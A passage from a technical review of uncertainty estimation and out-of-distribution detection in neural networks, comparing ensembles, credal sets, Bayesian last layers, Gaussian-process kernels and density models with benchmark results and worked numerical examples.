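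Building credal sets from an ensemble takes as much computation as the ensemble itself. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) constructs them from a single trained network, even one whose weights are inaccessible. The method shifts the logit of one class up and down, by the same amount for every image, until the likelihood of the training data drops to a chosen fraction of its original value. The two extreme shifts give the upper and lower limits for that class's probability.

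These shifts depend only on the training data, so the resulting set is a function of the network's ordinary softmax prediction and adds no information about novelty. If the permitted shift is ±0.05, the blurred figure's "pedestrian" probability ranges from 0.49 to 0.51 and the kangaroo's from 0.79 to 0.81. Before rounding, the kangaroo's interval is slightly narrower, so the set wrongly indicates less uncertainty about the kangaroo than about the blurred figure, as the single network's prediction did.

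| Score | Clear pedestrian | Blurred figure | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus highest probability, single network | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Entropy, single network (bits) | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Entropy of the ensemble's average (bits) | 0.28 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Mutual information, ensemble (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Vacuity, evidential network | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Negative log density of the features | 2.8 | 2.7 | 15.2 |
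| Entropy difference, credal set (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Generalised Hartley, credal set (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The table uses α = (96, 2, 2) for the clear pedestrian. The lower five rows distinguish the kangaroo only because the example supposes that each method's assumption holds. Whether these assumptions hold in practice has to be tested.

### How the methods compare on ImageNet

In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues applied the methods to a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the familiar data. Two of the OOD collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, are "near", which means they resemble the familiar images. SSB-hard contains classes easily confused with the ImageNet ones, and NINCO contains 5,879 images that its makers checked individually for ImageNet objects. The two "far" collections are iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and Textures. The table gives the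 average AUROC over three runs for some of the methods.

| Method | Networks trained | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | 1 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 1 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| VBLL | 1 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
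| Posterior network | 1 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| DDU | 1 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 1 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 10 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal set from shifted logits | 1 | 0.644 | 0.678 |

Only seven of the 23 methods had a higher AUROC than the ordinary network on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. One of them was temperature scaling, which just divides all the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. The highest near-OOD AUROC, 0.806, came from credal relative likelihood, which trains ten networks and initially biases some of them towards particular classes.

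Hofman and colleagues count evidential models among the worst performers, and cite earlier criticism that such models do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The posterior network did come last in both columns, and was barely better than chance. The standard evidential network was also clearly worse than the ordinary network, but better than VBLL and the shifted logits. On CIFAR-10, a variant called the natural posterior network got 0.26 and 0.22, so it was usually less uncertain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. It was also much worse than the other methods at ranking its own errors, so its training may have gone wrong.

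The ImageNet set-up may have disadvantaged some methods. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and the members of the deep ensemble differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning, so they were probably more alike than networks trained from scratch. DDU and SNGP had to impose their distance constraints on a network that had learned its features without them. On CIFAR-10, where training started from random weights, DDU reached 0.899 on near-OOD and 0.935 on far-OOD images, about the same as the ensemble's 0.901 and 0.928. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for general use and DDU where computation is limited. The CIFAR-10 results support recommending DDU much better than the ImageNet results do, since on ImageNet DDU did worse than the ordinary network on near-OOD images.

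### The choice of formula

The same predictions can give quite different scores under different formulas. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares mutual information with two alternatives. The Brier version replaces the divergence in the formula for I with the squared distance between each prediction and the average, which gives 0.17 for the kangaroo. The zero-one version takes each network's highest probability, subtracts the probability that network gives to the class with the highest average probability, and averages the differences across networks. This gives 0.23 for the kangaroo, but it gives zero whenever all the networks favour the same class, however much their confidence differs.

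They tested dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation on three OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of method and dataset. For the ensemble with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, it scored 0.860, compared with 0.852 for the Brier version and 0.762 for the zero-one version. Its lead over the Brier version was never more than 0.013. They suggest it does better because the logarithm penalises overconfident predictions more. They also warn against treating it as the best measure in general, since AUROC depends on the kind of shift in the test as well as the quality of the score.

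The *probly* benchmark largely confirms the ranking, but the gap is bigger on some ImageNet tests. For the deep ensemble on NINCO, mutual information scored 0.849 and the Brier version 0.787.

*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the warning was justified. The study applied six formulas to identical predictions from six types of network, with ten runs each. One of the formulas, label-wise variance, is algebraically the same as the Brier version. Averaged over the network types, it performed better than mutual information on two of the four OOD tests and worse on the other two.

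Two formulas that the 2025 comparison did not include beat mutual information on all four tests. One is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions have to move to coincide:

$$W = \frac{1}{2}\,\min_{q}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_k \lvert p_{m,k} - q_k\rvert$$

The generalised Hartley measure had the highest average score on every test. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, it scored 0.830, compared with 0.817 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.766 for mutual information.

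The generalised Hartley measure requires a calculation for every possible group of classes. Three classes form 8 groups, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes form $2^{1000}$. The *probly* benchmark therefore used the entropy difference for the credal wrapper. Wang and colleagues found this formula to be the worst of the six on images of ships, though better than mutual information on the CIFAR-10 tests. It is crude because it depends only on the highest and lowest entropy in the set, not on the set's shape between them.

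Even so, the credal wrapper did well on ImageNet. It reuses the ten networks of the deep ensemble, so the two methods differ only in how they compute a score from the same predictions. On the near-OOD images, training nine extra networks raised the AUROC from 0.777 to 0.783, and switching to the credal wrapper's formula raised it to 0.800. On the far-OOD images, the extra networks made the larger difference.

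## When neural network uncertainty rises with distance from the training data, and when it does not

Every uncertainty score from a neural network depends on how the network extrapolates beyond its training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. This makes the classifier's confidence a poor signal for detecting such inputs as OOD.

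### Why ReLU classifiers become more confident far away

The output of a network with one input and a single layer of 100 ReLUs is a line with at most 100 kinks. Beyond the last kink it is straight forever. With more inputs and layers, the network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. The ray can't return to a convex region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good. There the logits are

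$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The gap between two classes' logits therefore grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant. Suppose there are two classes, a is zero and the gap is 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. If the input is ten times as large, the gap is 20 and the confidence is above 0.999999, even if the new input resembles neither class. The theorem requires only that no two rows of V are identical, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce identical rows.

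Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger inputs. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the gap between them from 20 to 2, but an input 100 times the original size brings it back to 20. With two classes, the division also doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

Other architectures behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bumps centred on the training points, each of which fades with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that its predictions approach an even split between the K classes. The probability of every class is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

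$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here γ sets how quickly the bumps fade, and A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. If there are two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, then both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 beyond a distance of 2.5.

The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Networks are still often highly confident on strange images, and Hein and colleagues propose reducing this by making half of each training batch noise images, for which the network learns to give every class the same probability. In a stronger version, the training procedure also searches near each noise image for the variation on which the network is most confident, and trains on that. Hein and colleagues report lower confidence on noise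 and on images from unrelated datasets. But the method requires engineers to guess in advance what unfamiliar inputs might look like.

### Ensembles end in a vote

Using an ensemble of ReLU networks does not guarantee that uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that when a single input feature grows without limit, as a faulty sensor reading might, the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy and the mutual information all settle at fixed values. This holds for single networks, ensembles and dropout, provided that every logit depends on the growing feature in the outermost region.

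Far enough from the training data, each network in an ensemble normally gives one class a probability of almost 1. Each network's entropy is then almost zero, so the mutual information is approximately the entropy of the networks' votes. With five networks and two classes, that is 0 bits for a 5–0 vote, 0.72 for 4–1 and 0.97 for 3–2. Moving the input further away does not change these values. An ensemble therefore flags a distant input only if its members happen to predict different classes there.

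Ulmer and Cinà plotted the scores on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons and found large regions of constant uncertainty for a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. The theorem also has exceptions along decision boundaries parallel to an axis, where predictions may stay uncertain. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the theorem extends to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use.

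High confidence far from the training data can be justified. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, argues that an extreme example of a class can be far from the data and still clearly belong to that class. For a classifier that has learned to tell cars from lorries by their length, a 30-metre vehicle is unlike anything in the training data, but it is certainly not a car. *JUCAL* proposes that uncertainty should usually be higher for an input that is equally far away in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes. An engineer who wants an alarm for every unfamiliar input would still want high uncertainty for the 30-metre vehicle, since it may also move in unfamiliar ways.

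### A Bayesian last layer limits the confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, such as the one from the Laplace approximation, keeps the far-away confidence of a two-class network below 1. If the gap between the logits has mean m and standard deviation s, the confidence is approximately

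$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The features entering the last layer grow in proportion to the input, so m and s eventually do too. Suppose m is 2 and s is 1 for the original input, and both grow tenfold when the input does. The ratio in the formula then approaches 2 divided by √(π/8), or 3.19, and the confidence levels off at about 0.96. (The exact average would level off at 0.977, because the formula is an approximation.)

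This is better than 1 but may be useless for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The confidence for the original input is 0.84, so a detector that flags any input with confidence below 0.9 would flag the original and accept the one a thousand times as far away.

The limit depends on how precisely the data determine the weights. The theorem's upper limit on the confidence is

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

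where μ contains the mean weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their smallest variance in any direction. If μ has length 2 and that variance is 0.01, the upper limit is above 0.999999. More training data usually reduce the variance, so the guarantee becomes weaker as the network learns. Engineers can widen the Gaussian by assuming a larger prior variance, but this also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs.

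The theorem doesn't cover classification with ten classes, and experiments there gave mixed results. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise images by 2,000, far outside the range of real images, and tested whether the network's confidence could be used to detect them. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the Bayesian last layer reached an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Bayesian last layer's average confidence on the noise was 99.9% and its AUROC was only 0.10. A Gaussian over the weights of all the layers did much better on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.97, but took 21.5 seconds instead of 0.9 to process the test images. On CIFAR-10 it was slower than the last-layer version and worse at detecting the noise.

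Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLUs. The standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean, so their ratio never falls. They add infinitely many random ReLUs whose kinks are spread evenly over the whole input range. At a distance x from the origin, all the ReLUs with kinks c between 0 and x are active, and each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². The total is

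$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}$$

The standard deviation therefore grows as the 1.5th power of the distance while the mean grows linearly, so the confidence approaches an even split between the classes. The combined effect of these ReLUs is a Gaussian process with a simple kernel, so engineers can add its variance to an already trained network without building the ReLUs. The table continues the example above, with an assumed extra variance of 0.1 times the cube of the scaling factor.

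| Input multiplied by | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian last layer with extra ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | above 0.999999 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | above 0.999999 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999999 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Even in the last column, confidence rises before it falls. The theorem concerns only the limit, and confidence is still higher for an input ten times as large than for the original.

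Real OOD images are rarely far from the training data in pixel values, so Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also add the variance to the network's internal features. On MNIST, this reduced FPR@95 from 24.8% to 3.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it fell only from 69.5% to 65.8%, so the detector still accepted about two thirds of the OOD images. Tuning the extra variance on noise images lowered the CIFAR-100 rate to 63.0%, but made the predicted probabilities on in-distribution images slightly less accurate. I would therefore treat the guarantee for inputs infinitely far from the data as protection against absurd inputs, such as those from a broken sensor, and expect much less from it on photographs of new objects.

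### The prior over functions decides what happens between and beyond the data

A Gaussian over the weights only crudely approximates the Bayesian posterior, so Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, tested whether exact inference detects unfamiliar inputs reliably. They used networks with infinitely wide layers and suitably scaled random weights. Such a network is a Gaussian process whose kernel follows from the architecture, so its posterior variance can be computed exactly. They fitted these networks by regression to a small dataset with two clusters and plotted the standard deviation of the predictions.

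The uncertainty of the infinitely wide ReLU network tracked the location of the training data less well than that of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. Finite-width networks, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo), had uncertainty much like that of the infinite network even at moderate widths. This suggests that the prior over functions is responsible, since a better approximation would only come closer to the same unsuitable posterior.

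They also give a thought experiment that shows why Bayesian inference alone does not guarantee high uncertainty far from the data. Suppose a model allows only two functions that differ at every input. The data soon show which one is right, and the epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far from the data. Uncertainty remains in unfamiliar regions only if the prior contains many functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

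For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the kernel is, up to a constant,

$$k(x,x') = \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\;\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. It depends on their direction and size, and not on the distance between them. The table shows the variance after a single noise-free measurement at (1, 0), compared with a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1.

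| New input | Distance from the measurement | Variance, ReLU kernel | Variance, squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (−1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The ReLU kernel gives no uncertainty at (10, 0), because multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by ten multiplies its output by ten. The value at (1, 0) therefore determines the value at every point on the ray from the origin through (1, 0). At (0, 0.1) the variance is low because all these functions are close to zero near the origin. With biases, the variance along the ray is not exactly zero, but the prior variance still grows with the size of the input. D'Angelo and Henning, who extended the workshop paper, conclude that the argument linking posterior variance to the density of the data fails for these kernels.

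They also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The most uncertain digit image had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain image of clothing from another dataset, which shows only that the two groups overlap. More worryingly, the points of lowest uncertainty were not always images that looked like the training data.

Replacing ReLUs with cosines can help, because the kernel is then close to the squared-exponential one and the uncertainty behaves similarly. Infinitely wide RBF networks also have a related kernel, but their uncertainty falls again far from the origin, where all the basis functions approach zero and the networks agree. This is consistent with the theorem that RBF classifiers become unsure, because when every network predicts an even split, the entropy is high but the mutual information, which measures disagreement,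 is zero. An alarm based on entropy would flag that input, while one based on disagreement would accept it.

The prior over the weights also affects how uncertain a network is away from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network with two different weight priors, one of which gave the weights a smaller variance in wider layers. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data were very different. An engineer therefore couldn't use accuracy on familiar test inputs to determine which version is the better OOD detector.

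Some methods choose the weight prior so that the network approximates a Gaussian process with a desired kernel. They fit the prior only in a region that the engineer specifies beforehand, and the approximation may fail outside it. An engineer who knew where all the unfamiliar inputs would come from could specify a large enough region, but this is hard in practice, as is choosing the right noise images for training.

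### Why better generalisation can mean less uncertainty

In the earlier comparison, a periodic kernel predicted held-out data better than a squared-exponential kernel, but its uncertainty did not stay high away from the measurements. The usual model-selection criteria would favour the periodic kernel. In D'Angelo and Henning's experiment, its log marginal likelihood was about 4 higher on average, which means the data were nearly 60 times as probable under the periodic kernel.

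D'Angelo and Henning use a bound on the model's expected error to explain the conflict between generalizing well and being uncertain on OOD inputs. The bound has one term for the error on the training data and another for how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A prior that contains only plausible functions keeps the second term small, because the data rule out fewer of them. But high uncertainty on OOD inputs requires a prior with many functions that take different values on those inputs.

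*Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows that uncertainty can also be high when the answer is available. Its training data cover 61% of one period of a periodic law. Some test inputs outside this range fall inside it once the period is subtracted, so the data and the law together determine their answers. A formula fitted to the data predicted these answers with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. On average, these inputs were farther from the training data than the inputs whose answers were not determined (1.16 against 0.82), and an ensemble disagreed about them more (0.78 against 0.57). A detector that rejects inputs by distance or disagreement would therefore mostly reject inputs whose answers can be determined.

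Distance from the training data is still useful. The formula is right only if the law continues to hold outside the training range, which can't be confirmed from the training data. If a wrong prediction would damage a robot, it is safer to treat distant inputs as unfamiliar until new measurements confirm the law. If the law is well established, the same caution leaves much of what the model has learned unused.

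### Feature collapse

Methods that measure distance between a network's internal features can also fail because the network may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as its training data. For example, upright posture and the absence of wheels may be enough to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists and cars. A network trained on that task can then ignore a kangaroo's tail and fur and map it to the same features as a pedestrian. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse.

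In the previous section's example, the kangaroo's features were far from those of every class, and its score was 15.2. If the network had mapped the kangaroo to the same point as the clear pedestrian, it would have received the pedestrian's score of 2.8. A Gaussian process on top of these features would fail in the same way.

The remedy is the two-sided constraint already mentioned, which limits how much the network may shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs. Residual connections provide it as follows. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, then

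$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

A single block with c = 0.5 keeps two inputs at least half their original distance apart. But the factors multiply, so ten such blocks guarantee only about a thousandth of the original distance. Many networks also reduce the number of dimensions. ResNet-50, for example, turns about 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 features. A continuous function from a larger to a smaller number of dimensions must map some different inputs to the same point, so the lower limit can't hold for all images.

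A network should not preserve every difference between images. An image of a pedestrian in fog may differ in nearly every pixel from one of the same pedestrian in sunshine, and a good classifier should ignore most of that difference. If the constraint to preserve differences is too strict, the network keeps irrelevant details and may generalise worse, but if it is too loose, the features may collapse.

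*On Feature Collapse* proposes DUE, which places an approximate Gaussian process on the constrained features. According to the paper, DUE needs no more computation than an ordinary classifier and, when trained on CIFAR-10, detected images of house numbers as OOD better than all other single-pass methods. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUE and the related methods DUQ and DDU among the best OOD detectors, even though they need little computation. DDU's weaker results on ImageNet, where it started from a pretrained network, suggest that the main drawback of these methods may be the need to train a large network from scratch.

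In their first paper, Kristiadi and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network, without a constraint on distances. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, it reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.958 for the ordinary network's confidence. With CIFAR-100, it reached only 0.631, compared with 0.788. Feature collapse might explain the second result, but the experiment didn't test this.

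Engineers can at least check how their own detector behaves. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) defines an uncertainty estimate as distance-aware if it always increases with distance from the training data. Nobody can check this at every input, so the paper samples test points and directions and measures how often uncertainty rises with movement away from the nearest reference point. D'Angelo and Henning also suggest generating inputs for which the model is very certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. If they don't, a good score on a few OOD datasets is weak evidence, since those datasets cover only a tiny part of the images a camera might capture.

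### Conditions for uncertainty to rise

The conditions depend on the type of model:

- In a single classifier, the differences between the logits must shrink away from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in RBF networks and that the opposite happens in almost every direction in ReLU networks.
- With a Gaussian distribution over the weights, the standard deviation of the logits must grow faster than their mean. In the analysis by Kristiadi and colleagues, a finite ReLU network fails this condition and the infinite-feature extension satisfies it.
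- The members of a ReLU ensemble must favour different classes far from the data, because Ulmer and Cinà's theorem says that their disagreement eventually stops changing.
- With exact Bayesian inference, the prior must leave many functions possible wherever there are no data. According to D'Angelo and Henning's analysis, the squared-exponential kernel does this, but the ReLU kernel does not do so reliably.
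- The prior must not extend the known answers to the unfamiliar region, as the periodic kernel did in D'Angelo and Henning's experiment.
- If the score uses internal features, these must preserve whatever makes the input unfamiliar, which is the purpose of the two-sided constraint in *On Feature Collapse*.

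## Why being unsure of the label is not the same as facing something new

A classifier's predictive uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it the wrong quantity for OOD detection, even when computed well, because a detector has to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input and still assign a wrong label to a new one with confidence.

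LeNet-5, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks, classified images of dogs as trucks with high confidence, almost the same as for real trucks. Nothing in its training discouraged this, because it only had to learn what separates trucks from cars. The confidence scores for dogs and real trucks overlap almost completely, so no threshold can separate them.

### Errors in both directions

ImageNet gives every image one label, but many of its images show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a cup. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images. They come from the same distribution as the training data, yet the average predictive uncertainty was much higher for them than for other images from that distribution. Uncertainty separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, with an AUROC of only about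 0.6.

The opposite error, accepting unfamiliar images as familiar, is at least as common. The researchers tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. When the score was one minus the highest softmax probability, the models accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Three other scores based on the logits also averaged more than 60%. On the "striped" class of the Textures collection, every score performed close to chance.

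The table gives FPR@95 for four of the models. The last three are more recent than ResNet-50, and ViT-G/14 DINOv2 is a large network pretrained on internet-scale data.

| Model | ImageNet-OOD, highest probability | ImageNet-OOD, entropy | Textures, highest probability | Textures, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 82% | 66% | 52% |
| ViT-S/16 DINO | 76% | 81% | 61% | 36% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 79% | 55% | 48% |
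| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 33% |

Textures, which look less like ImageNet photographs, are easier to detect than ImageNet-OOD images. The largest model does best, but even with the better of its two scores, it fails to flag a third of the textures.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It is right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. The OOD pairs came from SNLI, which consists of image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The paper's main text reports an FPR@95 above 0.95 for SNLI and above 0.92 for QNLI. The appendix results match the main text for SNLI, but are only 0.83 to 0.88 for QNLI.

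An uninformative score would accept 95% of the OOD pairs at this threshold, so the SNLI result is no better than chance and the QNLI result is slightly better. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, and BART may well have labelled most of the captions correctly. In that case its confidence was justified, and the detector's failure to flag the captions did no harm. QNLI is more worrying because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the three labels don't fit that task.

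### What the features leave out

Detectors that measure distance between features don't use the label probabilities, but they still depend on what the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks. When they tried to detect dogs by their Mahalanobis distance (the distance to the nearest class centre, scaled by how much the features normally vary), the AUROC was 0.537. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', which is the feature collapse described earlier.

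To estimate how well a model's features can separate familiar images from OOD ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both, using labeled examples. A real detector never has such labels, so this classifier approximates the best result that any method using those features could achieve. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2. Across 12 models, this shortfall shrank only slowly as model size increased. They call the shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features.

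Actual detectors did considerably worse than this classifier, largely because most features are unrelated to what makes an image new. Suppose new images differ from familiar ones in a single feature, by three standard deviations. A detector that uses only this feature has an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 99 independent features that don't differ lowers the AUROC of the total distance to 0.67, and adding 499 lowers it to 0.58.

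Li and colleagues measured this effect by restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD collection, which raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will appear can't choose the best directions in advance.

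*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar gap on documents, text and images. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap. The gap varied a lot. For memos among other business documents, the classifier scored 0.985 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937, which would be good enough for many purposes. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.88 and the best detector fitted only to familiar data scored 0.60.

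Balachandran also found a testing mistake that can make detectors look worse than they are. One test counted the memos as OOD even though both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector included them. The detector correctly rated the memos as familiar, so its AUROC was only 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs found symptoms of this mistake in only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes those symptoms to the similarity of the two datasets. The mistake therefore probably doesn't explain the poor results on standard benchmarks.

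### Training on outliers and modelling the density

If a classifier has no reason to be unsure about new inputs, engineers can give it one. Outlier exposure adds images from other sources to the training and teaches the network to divide its probability evenly between the K classes on them. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \text{familiar}}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb E_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

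where α sets the weight of the outliers. This resembles the training on noise images that Hein and colleagues proposed, but with real images.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, using α = 0.5 and three random seeds. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on unfamiliar-looking images of known classes, such as blurred or noisy ones and photographs from other collections. It also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images apparently also makes it unsure about unfamiliar images of the classes it knows. The experiment used one architecture, one outlier collection and one value of α, so the loss of accuracy might be smaller with other choices.

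Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. In another experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another approach is to drop the labels and estimate the density p(x) of the familiar inputs, which seems more relevant to OOD detection. But p(x) alone is not enough, because by Bayes' rule the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x).

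Li and colleagues give an example with one-dimensional data. Familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with variance 1. An exact density model flags inputs far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose mean lies far to the left of all the data, rates larger inputs as more likely to be OOD and gets 0.92. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model would get only 0.08. A better density model therefore doesn't always make a better detector, though the exact density is the safer choice when nobody knows where new inputs will lie.

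The same happened with real images. When the researchers deliberately worsened a density model of ResNet-50 features, it became better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately, even though it had never been trained on them.

### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with unlimited familiar data?

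Epistemic uncertainty should at least avoid false alarms on ambiguous familiar inputs, as it did for the blurred figure in the earlier example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports that, in laser scans of streets, an ensemble's total entropy flagged the border between pavement and vegetation, where the label is ambiguous, but missed a new placard. The paper's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.91, although it accepted 40% of the OOD points at the usual threshold.

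Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about the label. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior over the model's parameters narrows to a single point, so all the plausible models agree and epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input. A kangaroo is still new to a network that has seen a billion pedestrians, but even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not flag it in this limit. Epistemic uncertainty must therefore measure something other than novelty.

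They illustrated this by training a last layer on a ResNet-18's fixed features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and using the Laplace approximation to estimate that layer's uncertainty. As they added training data, OOD detection performance fell toward that of a network with no epistemic uncertainty.

The argument is right when the familiar data completely determine the model's parameters. Take the straight line f(x) = wx, with a prior variance of 1 for the slope and a noise variance of 0.01. After 100 readings at x = 1 m, the variance of f at x = 10 m is 0.01, and after a million readings it is 0.000001, even though there are no readings at 10 m. A last layer on fixed features behaves similarly. Gillis and Trappenberg state as a general rule that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data.

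Adding training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) gives a simple example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B. The label of each A input is a fair coin flip. Every B input has the same label, which is equally likely to be either of two values. If all the training data is of kind A, it contains no information about B's label, so the epistemic uncertainty about B stays at one bit however much of it there is. A single labelled example of B removes that uncertainty.

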